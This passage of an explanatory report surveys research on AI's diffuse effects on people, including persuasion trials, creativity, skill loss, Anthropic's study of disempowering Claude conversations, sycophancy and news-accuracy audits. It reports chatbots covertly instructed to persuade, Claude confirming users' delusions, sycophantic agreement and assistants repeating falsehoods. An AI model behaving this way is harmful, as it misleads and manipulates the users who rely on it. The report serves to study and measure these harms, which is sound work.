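Warnings can work in other settings. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy. Support rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale among people who received no disclosure, and by 13.1 points among those who saw a prominent "AI-generated" label. It rose by only 6.3 points among those who saw both the label and the chatbot's instructions, which told it to persuade them and to conceal that aim.

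The label probably failed because it gave people no new information. At least 98% of each group knew they had talked to an AI chatbot, and almost 30% of the people who saw no label falsely remembered one. Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required chatbot providers to make sure users know they are dealing with AI. In this experiment, disclosing that had practically no effect on persuasion, but disclosing the chatbot's purpose halved it.

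*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that even a general warning before a conversation can help. Warnings may work better against a chatbot than against a writing assistant because people can argue with a chatbot, whereas people using a slanted assistant argue for its position in their own essays. This is only a guess, since the experiments also differed in their topics, models and warnings. Disclosing a chatbot's purpose protects people only if its operator is willing to admit that purpose.

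AI can also influence people who never chose to talk to it. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), 2,004 people looked at mock search results on disputed issues. Those whose results included an AI summary reported opinions closer to the summary's position. A summary at the top of the page shifted opinions more than one in the middle. Search companies decide where these summaries appear, so users have less choice about seeing them than about talking to a chatbot.

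### Persuasion towards true and false beliefs

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics and had time to prepare. AI still shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than they did.

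AI's advantage seems to come from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation, down from about 37, and did no better than debaters they had coached.

The accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with changes of opinion, and people's sense that their partner had "lied or made things up" was almost unrelated to the share of false claims. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reported an earlier trial with 76,977 people, in which the training methods and instructions that made AI more persuasive also made it less accurate. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point to the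 persuasive effect on average.

Most of the effect of a single conversation fades. In the 2025 trial, between 36% and 42% of it remained after a month. In the 2026 trials, an average shift of 12.9 points had shrunk to 1.9 when the researchers contacted people again, typically ten months later. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports changes that lasted about two weeks, but only 47 people completed the follow-up.

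The same persuasive power can correct false beliefs. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had 2,190 Americans talk with an AI system that used evidence to argue against a conspiracy theory they believed. Their belief fell by about 20% on average and had not risen again two months later. Related experiments published in 2025 found that such conversations also work when people think they are talking to a human, so the benefit does not depend on special trust in machines.

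Working with accurate AI can also improve people's own judgement. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) asked 120 people to estimate what percentage of a cloud of moving dots was going right. People saw an algorithm's answer only after giving each estimate, so they could learn from it but not copy it. With an accurate algorithm, their average error fell from 15.0 percentage points to 13.5.

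The biased algorithm made people more biased by about as much as the accurate one made them more accurate, but people reported that the accurate one had influenced them more. If people generally recognise helpful influence more easily than harmful influence, asking users whether AI has affected them will give too favourable a picture.

### Better ideas that are more alike

AI can improve each person's work while making everyone's work more similar, as the short-story experiment mentioned earlier found. Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, studied how this changes as more people use the same AI. One task was to explain why stars might be disappearing from the sky one by one. People working alone suggested aliens, a giant cloud, or an artist erasing an illusion. Three sample answers from the AI all involved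 dark matter.

The study collected 50 answers for each of eight tasks under each way of working with AI. Using AI generally raised the average quality of the answers but reduced their diversity, most of all when people simply copied what it wrote. Nguyen and colleagues measure diversity as the average difference between two answers picked at random. If a share *x* of people use AI, there are three kinds of pair, which gives:

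diversity = (1 − *x*)² × *H* + *x*² × *A* + 2*x*(1 − *x*) × *M*

Here *H* is the average difference between two answers that people wrote alone, *A* between two that people wrote with AI, and *M* between one of each. Suppose *H* is 1, *A* is 0.5 and *M* is 0.9. Diversity falls by only about 0.05 when the first 20% of people adopt AI, but by about 0.15 when the last 20% do. An early study might therefore find little to worry about. If AI's ideas are so unlike people's that *M* is greater than *H*, diversity will at first increase.

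How people use AI also affects how varied their work is. In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, Dong and Yakura (2026) asked native and non-native English speakers to invent metaphors. When AI supplied the ideas, the metaphors became more alike. When people invented their own and AI only helped explain them, the metaphors stayed about as varied as those of people working alone, though the explanations became more similar.

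A separate panel of 351 people, who did not know which metaphors involved AI, generally rated those based on AI's ideas as more creative, which gives writers a reason to choose that method even though it reduces variety. Non-native speakers were an exception when they worked in their own language, which improved both their ratings and the variety of the group's ideas. Most writers would not notice the loss of variety on their own, because each sees a better metaphor but not the hundreds of similar ones.

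Groups that use AI can still keep their ideas varied. *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (2026), a review, describes an experiment in which mixed groups of humans and AI kept their ideas varied for longer than groups of AI alone, because people kept adding new ones. Nguyen and colleagues also found that ideas stayed more varied when people could develop them back and forth with the AI and when the AI drew on several models or personas.

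### Skills after the help ends

People might also come to depend on AI for things they used to do or would otherwise have learned. In a 2026 trial, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin of Anthropic asked 52 software developers to learn an unfamiliar set of programming tools. On a later quiz taken without AI, those who had used an AI assistant scored 50%, while those who had worked unaided scored 67%.

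Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect among nearly a thousand secondary-school pupils in Turkey. Pupils who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot solved 48% more problems correctly than those who used only books and notes. In a later exam without the chatbot, they scored 17% lower than the book group, although they did not think they had learned less. A third group, whose chatbot gave hints instead of answers, did even better in practice and about as well as the book group in the exam. This suggests that better design can prevent most of the harm to learning.

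These trials are about learning something new. The evidence that experienced people lose existing skills is weaker. A 2025 observational study of Polish clinics found that doctors detected growths called adenomas in 28.4% of colonoscopies before the clinics introduced AI, and in 22.4% of colonoscopies done without AI afterwards. The doctors may have come to rely on the AI, but the study wasn't randomized, and a change in patients or workload could also explain some of the fall.

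Some effects on creative work may also outlast the use of AI. Nguyen and colleagues cite a study in which people's work remained more alike after they stopped using it.

### Why a small shift can matter

The 1.9-point shift that remained after ten months would hardly matter to one person, but it could matter to a society if people's shifts don't cancel out.

Suppose a million people estimate the risk of a new medicine on a 100-point scale, and each is typically wrong by 20 points. If their errors are independent and as likely to be too high as too low, they will mostly cancel, and the average will typically be off by only 0.02 points (20 ÷ √1,000,000). Now suppose everyone consults the same AI system, which raises each estimate by two points. Nobody would notice so small a change in their own estimate, but the average is now off by about two points, a hundred times as much as before. Asking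 another million people who use the same system would not remove this error.

The system does not have to affect everyone equally. If σ is the typical individual error, *N* the number of people and ρ the correlation between any two people's errors, the typical error of the average is:

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ *N*)

In a very large group, the average is typically off by about σ × √ρ, where σ is the typical individual error and ρ is the correlation between people's errors. If σ is 20 points, a correlation of just 0.01 puts the average off by about two points.

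A shift of two points can also change the result of a vote. Suppose people vote for a proposal if they score it above 50, and their scores follow a bell curve centred on 49 with a standard deviation of 25. About 48.4% would vote for it. If everyone's score rose by two points, about 51.6% would, and the proposal would pass. Mor Naaman, who worked on the writing-assistant experiments, told Science News that to flip an election "you only need 20,000 people in Pennsylvania".

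This reasoning assumes that the shifts all go the same way. If rival campaigns used equally persuasive AI, much of the effect might cancel out. The average shift would also be 0.1 points instead of two if only one person in twenty had the conversation. But people who use different products may still receive similar errors if the products share an underlying model. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) summarises research showing that widespread reliance on one model can produce correlated errors. By the same arithmetic, an accurate system that millions of people consult could correct a mistake they all share.

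### Short experiments and years of use

Parikh, McCormick and colleagues (2026), in *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence*, compare experiments like these to studying diet by measuring a single meal. Most of the experiments lasted minutes or hours and tested one task, and many used models that companies have since replaced with more capable ones. They show what AI can do to people, but they don't measure its effect on people who have used it every day for years.

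Repetition could make the effects larger or smaller. If ten conversations each produced a lasting shift of 1.9 points and the effects added up, opinion would move by 19 points. But people might instead grow used to a chatbot's arguments and stop responding to them. Glickman and Sharot found that a biased AI's influence built up over 300 trials. In each trial, people judged whether a group of faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw the AI's answer. Exactly half the groups were more sad, but people judged 51% of all groups to be more sad in the first block of trials and 61% in the last. No such change occurred when people saw other humans' answers. The experiment was too short to show where the increase would stop.

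A few researchers have started to follow people for longer. *Talk2AI* (2026) is a set of conversations between AI and 770 Italian adults, who each took part four times. Records of real chatbot use can cover more time and many more people, but users choose how much to use AI, so its effects are harder to separate from their reasons for using it.

Long experiments also need a comparison group that avoids AI, and ambient exposure makes one hard to find. Volunteers who gave up chatbots for a year would end what Parikh and colleagues call *personal exposure*, which comes from a person's own use of AI, but their friends, doctors and news sites might still use it.

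Parikh and colleagues propose following teenagers without depression for a year, recording their chatbot use through surveys and app logs, and seeing who becomes depressed. They acknowledge that teenagers prone to depression may be more likely to seek out chatbots, which could make chatbots look more harmful than they are. Companies may also update the chatbots during the year, so the teenagers would not be using the same product throughout.

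## What data from deployed AI systems show

Records of real chatbot use can show how often a worrying kind of conversation happens, but not how people would have fared without AI. Outsiders can also test how accurate chatbots are.

### A week of conversations with Claude

*Who's in Charge?*, by Mrinank Sharma, Miles McCain, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, was the first large study of whether everyday AI use disempowers people. It covers about 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic. The study measures effects on individual users, whereas *Gradual disempowerment*, which Douglas and Duvenaud had also co-written, concerns humanity's influence over its institutions.

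Sharma and colleagues call a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that they have false beliefs about reality, make value judgements that are not authentically theirs, or act against their own values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI assistant might falsely convince them that the forest is degraded scrubland, or pressure them into ranking economic needs above wildlife, which they would not normally do. It might also draft a public comment that misstates their position, and they might be too busy to correct it.

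Losing a skill does not by itself count as disempowerment, for example when someone with GPS can no longer navigate by the stars. Losing political leverage does not count either, as long as people understand what has happened and still act on their values. The citizens in the earlier example who could no longer threaten their government with a strike might therefore all score zero.

The researchers could not see what users valued or what they did after closing the chat, so they looked for *disempowerment potential*, meaning signs that a conversation could disempower someone. A small AI model first discarded irrelevant conversations, such as coding help, which left 110,233. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each one from "none" to "severe" on three scales. Severe potential for reality distortion meant, for example, that Claude had confirmed a delusion or supplied invented information.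 To protect privacy, the researchers read only software-generated summaries of groups of similar conversations.

The table combines rates from the paper and from Anthropic's published summary. The last column counts conversations in which the user seemed to have adopted a false belief or acted against their own values as a result.

| Type of distortion | Mild potential | Moderate potential | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
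|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

The rates vary widely by topic. Moderate or severe potential of some kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle (nearer 9.5% in Anthropic's chart), roughly 5% of those about health or about society and culture, and under 1% of those about software. In some of the worst cases, users described a conspiracy to stalk them and Claude replied with words like "CONFIRMED". In others, Claude wrote romantic messages word for word over dozens of exchanges and told the user how many hours to wait before sending the next one.

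At a rate of 0.076%, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 a day with severe potential for reality distortion. The number of people involved is harder to estimate. It would be more than half a million a week if each of these conversations involved a different person, but about 106,000 if each person had five a week. Anthropic says these patterns most often involve people who ask for guidance repeatedly, so the smaller number may be closer, though each of those people would then be exposed more often.

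Rates this low are also sensitive to mistakes, so their order of magnitude is more trustworthy than the exact figures. When a person labelled 50 conversations to check the AI's ratings, the AI's rating matched 74% of the time and was within one level 96% of the time. If the AI wrongly rated one in ten moderate cases of reality distortion as severe, those mistakes would make up roughly half of the severe total, because moderate cases are about five times as common as severe ones. Mistakes in the other direction would hide severe cases, and the first filter lost about 12% of the conversations that had moderate or severe potential.

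### Why potential is not harm

In Sharma's terms, a doctor has a lot of disempowerment potential because they control which drugs a patient can get and explain the illness to them. Whether the patient suffers depends on how the doctor uses that potential. Similarly, a user who asks Claude to write a break-up message may have been thinking about the break-up for months and may just be bad at writing.

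The researchers found some conversations that had apparently led to harm. Some users ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators because of beliefs that Claude had endorsed. Others sent a message that Claude had drafted and came back to say "it wasn't me". Sharma and colleagues think their counts are probably too low, since few people return to a chatbot to report that its advice went wrong, and people who have come to believe a falsehood don't know it. But they had only a handful of confirmed examples for testing the part of the system that looked for signs of harm.

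The researchers also looked for a trend over time, using more than 500,000 older conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down, because Anthropic keeps most conversations for only a limited time. The share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%.

This could be a real increase or a change in who gives ratings. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 rated conversations have this potential and 300 are complaints about basic mistakes. If a better model eliminates those complaints, the share with this potential rises from 5% to about 7% (50 of 700), even though the number stays the same. The share also rose within the riskiest topics, so a shift from coding to personal questions can't explain all of the increase. But users may also have become more willing to confide in Claude, and Sharma and colleagues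 could not separate these explanations.

Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm. Ratings fell below average when users showed signs of having acted against their own values, but stayed above average when users seemed to have adopted a false belief. A company that relied on complaints to find problems would therefore probably miss many of these false beliefs.

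User preferences also affect how companies train AI. A *preference model* is trained to predict which replies people would favour, and an assistant is then rewarded in training for replies that score well. Sharma and colleagues took 360 artificial prompts that were likely to produce disempowering replies, generated 32 replies to each, and selected the ones that a standard Anthropic preference model scored highest. This selection barely changed how common disempowering replies were. On those prompts at least, ordinary training would neither worsen the problem nor correct it.

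Many regular users say AI empowers them. In *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore, who consistently linked long-term use to gains in their own agency. Several of the researchers work for Google, and self-reports are weak evidence here because people in Glickman and Sharot's experiment noticed helpful influence more readily than harmful influence. Still, the first filter in the Claude study flagged fewer than 8% of conversations for a closer look, so most of these users could well be right.

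### A fault that Anthropic reduced

*Sycophancy* is an assistant's tendency to agree with its users or praise them more than the facts justify. It was the most common cause of reality distortion potential in Sharma's sample. It is also easier to measure than disempowerment, because a grader can judge a reply without knowing what the user did next.

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) examined about 639,000 conversations from March and April 2026, each from a different user. In roughly 38,000 of them, people asked what they should do in their own lives. An AI grader found sycophancy in 9% of these 38,000 conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Claude often agreed that a partner was in the wrong after hearing only one side. It was twice as likely to be sycophantic when users pushed back (18% against 9%), which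 they did most often about relationships.

Anthropic used these patterns to create artificial scenarios for training its next models. It then tested the new models by having them continue real conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic, with the earlier replies presented as their own. On relationship questions, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6. It also improved on other kinds of personal guidance.

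Much else had changed between the two models, and Anthropic does not claim that the new scenarios caused the improvement. If the test conversations were chosen partly because Opus 4.6 had failed in them, chance alone would also make its successor look better. The company also measured the fault, fixed it and graded the result itself, using its own AI at each stage. Nobody checked whether users' relationships improved, so the only measured improvement is in the model's behaviour, which is not yet societal correction.

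The change is still encouraging because a single developer could alter how its assistant behaved for all its users within months, while refiners took decades to remove lead from petrol. No disaster forced Anthropic to act, although sycophancy had embarrassed the industry since April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT too flattering. Even a modest improvement could matter. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), a longitudinal experiment, found small lasting effects on typical users that could add up across hundreds of millions of people.

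### How accurate assistants are on the news

Outsiders can test the accuracy of AI assistants without a company's records by asking several assistants the same questions and marking the answers. News organisations and fact-checkers have done much of this testing.

Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity for the European Broadcasting Union's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). They found a significant problem in 45% of the answers, according to *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study*, a summary by the broadcasters' association AIB. The most common problem was poor sourcing, such as a missing or misleading attribution, which affected 31% of answers. Major inaccuracies affected 20%. In the BBC's results, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% in a similar earlier test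 to 37% in this one.

In contrast, another audit from the same year found that false answers had become more common, probably in part because the tools had stopped declining to answer. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reported that ten leading AI tools repeated false claims in 35% of tests in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. In 2024 the tools declined to answer 31% of the questions, so about 26% of the answers they did give were false (18 ÷ 69). If they had answered every question at that error rate, the overall rate would have risen from 18% to 26% with no loss of accuracy. The other nine points could be a real decline in accuracy, or the questions they used to decline may have been harder. The share of questions they answered correctly also rose, from 51% to 65%.

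A tool that answers every question will sometimes guess. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis takes the questions a model fails to answer correctly and measures how often it gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. The published rates differ widely between models.

A model that guesses more often when it doesn't know the answer can still be wrong less often overall. If every guess is wrong, a model that knows 90% of the answers and guesses on half of the rest is wrong 5% of the time, while one that knows 50% and guesses on a fifth of the rest is wrong 10% of the time. But the size of the gap between models' guessing rates suggests that guessing is not inherent to the technology.

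Chatbots' error rates also need to be compared with those of other sources, since people who don't ask a chatbot will look elsewhere. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) compares them with search engines. In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard asked six chatbots 30 questions about false stories that Russia, China or Iran had spread. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time, and they left them unchallenged less often than ordinary search engines did. The AI summaries above search results did worse than both, and Google's users cannot turn its summaries off.

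Google objected that such questions are rare, which is fair, since a test of thirty questions about propaganda is weak evidence about answers on recipes or tax rules. NPR also cites a study from Washington University in St. Louis, which found that the cited sources did not support about one in nine claims in Google's summaries. Only a small fraction of those claims were made up, and the rest lacked a citation.

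Chatbots do worse on harder questions. News Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) describes a Forum AI study that put more than 3,100 questions to four chatbots. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained a factual error. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. The chatbots answered many of them reliably and did not repeat the central falsehoods on sensitive topics, but they sometimes presented old figures as current or described rules for one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere.

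Each audit used different questions and defined failure differently, so these percentages should not be read as a trend. Full Fact plans further rounds over the next year. A fixed set of questions repeated for a decade would be much more useful than a series of unrelated audits.

### More text or worse text

AI can also affect information quality by changing what people publish. By 2024, arXiv, a server where scientists post papers before peer review, was receiving more than 20,000 papers a month, up from fewer than 10,000 a decade earlier. In October 2025, its computer-science section stopped accepting review articles and position papers unless they had already passed peer review. arXiv said that AI had made such papers quick to write, and that most of the reviews it received were little more than annotated bibliographies.

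A rise in the number of papers can be mistaken for a fall in quality, and both can happen at once. Suppose a server used to receive 20,000 papers a month, of which 2,000 were thin, and now receives 40,000, of which 8,000 are thin. The share of thin papers has doubled from 10% to 20%, but the number of solid ones has also risen, from 18,000 to 32,000. Readers who pick papers at random are worse off, but those who can reliably find the solid ones are better off, and so is science, unless sorting the papers takes up the time people would have spent reading them.

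Editors who used to treat sophisticated writing as a sign of careful work can no longer do so, which makes it harder to sort papers by quality. *Scientific production in the era of large language models* (Kusumegi et al., 2025) studied papers from three preprint servers. Among papers that showed no sign of AI writing, those with more complex prose were more likely to reach a journal or conference, but among papers that seemed to involve AI, those with more complex prose were less likely to.

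For *More Articles Are Now Created by AI Than Humans* (2025), the marketing firm Graphite ran an AI detector on 65,000 English-language web articles. By late 2024, about half of new articles appeared to be machine-written, and the share then levelled off. Detectors make mistakes, and this share doesn't measure how much machine-written text people read. Graphite also found that these articles seldom appeared in Google's results.

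People may also contribute less to shared sources of knowledge because they can ask an AI privately. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) compared Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions, with similar sites in Russia and China, where people had limited access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where early versions of ChatGPT were less useful. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by about 25% relative to the other sites.

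The number of posts fell, but the quality of those that remained, judged by readers' votes, did not change. This is the reverse of the worry about arXiv. Programmers were presumably getting answers faster, or they would have kept posting. But an answer in a private chat helps only the person who asked, while one on a public site can also help thousands of later readers and provide training data for future AI.

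None of these studies measures whether people's beliefs have become more or less accurate, which is the outcome that matters most for epistemic quality. That accuracy could move in the opposite direction from the quality of web content or chatbots' audit results.

### People missing from the logs

Parikh and colleagues liken studying AI's effects on health through platform data to studying smoking only in people who buy cigarettes. They analysed a survey of 1,163 American adults, in which 57% used generative AI for at least one personal purpose. The other 43% would be missing from a chatbot company's logs. AI use also varied with education. Of adults without a high-school diploma, 73% rarely or never used AI, compared with 41% of those with a university degree. If users were healthier than non-users, education might therefore be the reason.

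Non-users also have ambient exposure to AI, for example when an insurer uses it to decide their claim or a hospital uses it to decide how soon a doctor sees them. Suppose ambient exposure lowers everyone's score on a knowledge test by three points, and personal use lowers it by another two. A study that compares users with non-users will find a loss of two points and miss the other three. If personal use instead raises scores by two points, the study will find a benefit even though everyone scores lower than before.

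Parikh and colleagues suggest using sudden changes, such as a new law or a change in a chatbot's safety filters, as natural experiments. Researchers used one such change, the switch to automatic pollution monitors, to discover that Chinese cities had under-reported their pollution. Those cities switched on different days, whereas an AI company may update its model for everyone at once, so a change in users' mood that week could be due to the update or to the news. Companies could solve this by updating some regions before others and letting researchers compare them.

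Researchers would also need outcomes to compare. No nationally representative survey yet links AI use to health, so researchers can describe who uses AI but not whether those users are better or worse off. Chatbot logs don't show this either, because they end when the user closes the window. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) notes that controlled trials can isolate causes and follow people for weeks, but participants may behave differently if they know that researchers are logging their chats.

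### Harms that never become incidents

Several organisations keep public lists of AI failures. The AI Incident Database collects reports, mostly from news stories, of events in which an AI system allegedly harmed someone or nearly did. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that automatically searches the news for such events. These lists are useful for sudden failures, since an engineer can look up how similar systems have gone wrong.

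Incident databases may never record a slow harm. The OECD's definition of an incident allows for a series of events, so the main obstacle is the databases' reliance on reporters, who need an event to report. A database will include a chatbot user's suicide but not a slight decline in how well each of a million users judges evidence. A list of London's smoke incidents compiled the same way would have included the Cattle Show Fog of 1873, because of the Queen's prize bull, but few of the other 900 or so foggy days that Hanlon counted.

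The number of entries is also a poor measure of harm because it can rise when more people use AI or more journalists write about it, as well as when AI does more damage. The number can fall when a kind of failure becomes so common that journalists stop reporting it.

### What outsiders can see

Governments require factories and drug companies to report data about the harm their products may do, and independent researchers can use it. Parikh and colleagues point out that AI companies mostly control the data needed to study the harm their own products may do. Outsiders can test what a chatbot says, as NPR did, but they usually can't see what people ask it, how often they return or which of them are in trouble.

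Researchers outside AI companies have some ways to study these conversations. Sharma's co-authors included outside academics, and the team published its rating instructions so that others could apply them to other assistants. *WildChat* (Zhao and colleagues, 2024) is a public collection of a million conversations with ChatGPT from people who agreed to share them in return for free access. People who accept such an offer may not be typical, and they know that others may read what they write. Many chatbots also let users download their own histories, and users could donate these to researchers along with information about their health or work.

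European law gives researchers stronger access to data, though mostly from services other than chatbots. Since October 2025, researchers approved under the Digital Services Act have been able to demand unpublished data from very large online platforms and search engines to study risks to society. The Act covers a chatbot only if the European Commission classifies it as one or the other.

Most of what is known about personal AI use at scale therefore depends on companies choosing to publish their data. Anthropic deserves some credit for releasing figures that make its product look bad. But it chose what to measure, and it could stop publishing at any time, as the US government did with readings from its embassies' air monitors.

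## How experts, the public and institutions have responded to AI harms

Companies hold most of the data on personal AI use, so experts, voters and governments have had to judge AI harms largely without it. Their statements and actions up to December 2026 offer a rough first test of whether diffuse harms get a weaker response than visible ones.

### What experts fear

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 272 AI specialists from 37 countries between September and November 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which participants answer the same questions several times and see the group's anonymous answers and reasons before each new round, so they can change their minds without deferring to whoever is most senior. 214 specialists completed all three rounds.

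The experts considered 24 risks over the next five years. For each risk in their own field, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). A risk given 10, 20, 30, 25 and 15 points, for example, would have an expected severity of 3.15. Catastrophic harm meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or something comparable, such as a global breakdown of truth and trust. All the experts also chose the three risks that concerned them most, whatever their field.

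| Place | Expected severity (out of 5) | Share choosing it as a top-three concern |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dangerous capabilities (3.49) | Weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%) |
| 2 | Competition between developers or states (3.49) | Centralisation of power (23.5%) |
| 3 | Weapons and cyberattacks (3.49) | Disinformation and influence (22.1%) |
| 4 | Centralisation of power (3.47) | Pollution of the information ecosystem (21.6%) |
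| 5 | False information (3.44) | Dangerous capabilities (21.6%) |

Information pollution ties for fourth place among the experts' concerns but is not in the top five for severity. False information, a related category that covers systems that inadvertently mislead people, is fifth for severity. Loss of human agency, which includes handing key decisions to AI, is not in the top five on either list. But centralisation of power, which overlaps with gradual disempowerment, is near the top of both, so experts are worried about more than sudden events.

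The severity scale may favour sudden harms. According to the study, experts may find it easier to picture a security disaster crossing one of the scale's thresholds than a gradual social change. Overreliance on AI, for example, came eighth among the experts' concerns but twentieth for severity. They may have been worried about effects the scale doesn't capture, or have chosen a familiar risk from outside their own field. For toxic or malicious content, the examples of catastrophic harm were civil wars and an inability to discern facts, so a small loss of accuracy in what everyone believes would rate very low.

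The scale can also exaggerate a slow harm. One participant pointed out that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 each lost a year's work, the $100 billion loss would be about enough to count as catastrophic, even if society as a whole were better off.

The experts put the chance of a catastrophe from false information by 2030 at 12.8%. That estimate deserves less trust than the rankings because the panelists study AI risks, and many may have joined because they were worried. Earlier research has also found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher odds than skilled forecasters do.

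Experts also estimated the risks if governments and companies took pragmatic, cost-effective precautions. They still gave five risks more than a 10% chance of causing catastrophe. Two were dangerous capabilities and weapons. The other three were environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and centralisation of power, all of which mostly develop slowly. One participant called centralisation of power "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", because the organisations that develop AI are well placed to capture its benefits.

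### Who experts think should act

For nearly all the risks, the experts rated AI users and the general public as highly or extremely vulnerable, but no more than moderately responsible for addressing them. They gave most of the responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies.

This gap is normal. Airline passengers are more vulnerable to a crash than the engineers who design the aircraft, but nobody expects passengers to inspect the engines. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the research team's own summary, points out that other dangerous industries deal with this gap through mandatory standards, liability and enforcement, and that comparable arrangements for AI are new or missing.

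Some participants disagreed about who was responsible. One compared blaming regulators for AI-enabled fraud to blaming judges for crime. Another thought the companies that put AI models into products were mainly responsible for information pollution, since they choose the defaults, the ranking and the audience. More evidence wouldn't settle this disagreement, because it is partly about what people owe each other.

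The study warns that when many organisations share a responsibility, they can all fail to take it on. It also warns that developers and governments could fail together, because competition discourages developers from taking precautions and gives them a reason to lobby for weaker rules. This is a more ordinary version of the common-cause failure in Kulveit's argument, and it doesn't require humans to lose control of AI.

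### What worries the public

Five surveys that worded the question differently all found that more Americans are negative than positive about AI (Roser, 2026, *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*). In the Pew Research Center's survey, 52% of people were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% chose the middle answer.

In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll released on 30 September, 73% of people were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. When asked which concerned them more, 52% chose people using AI to do harm and 33% chose AI agents acting by themselves. About three-quarters had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

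Jobs are another major worry. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll of 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago. About eight in ten thought protecting workers should be a high priority for the government, and about as many said the same of keeping AI under human control. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans were optimistic about AI's scientific advances but concerned about jobs, and wanted to slow AI's development without stopping it.

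So the public does worry about at least one slow and diffuse harm. It is less clear whether people worry about gradual disempowerment. Someone who wants AI "under human control" might be thinking of a rogue system that resists being shut down, or of a government that no longer needs its citizens. None of the five priorities Labow describes concerns the reliability of information.

People can also be concerned about a problem without making it a priority. They give up nothing by telling a pollster that something is important, and if they are asked about one problem at a time, they can call all of them important. Quinnipiac University asked a better question, whether companies should have to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". Support was 86%, but most respondents probably expected companies to bear the cost. A poll that asked people to accept higher taxes,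 or to give up a chatbot they liked, would better measure what they would sacrifice.

Voters who do prioritize AI may not know whom to vote for. In Labow's figures, 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% the Republicans, and 39% neither party. The parties' supporters agree about jobs and human control but not about how dangerous AI is. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats consider AI's risks very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans.

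### Data centres

On 3 November 2026, Americans voted on local measures to restrict data centres. CNBC counted 41 measures in ten states, and the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents of data centres objected to higher electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

The theories of Olson and Kingdon would predict a strong response to such a visible harm. The neighbours are few enough to organise, and their town or county can refuse permission.

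The result of 40 out of 41 votes is less overwhelming than it looks, because measures tend to reach the ballot where opponents have already organised. It is also too early to know whether the votes will lower anyone's bills or protect their water supply, and a developer who loses in one county may build in the next. Blocking a data centre also doesn't change the AI that the town's residents use. Voters can protect themselves from a local harm without affecting the wider one, like the American towns that built tornado shelters but passed no laws to limit carbon emissions.

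### Chatbots and children

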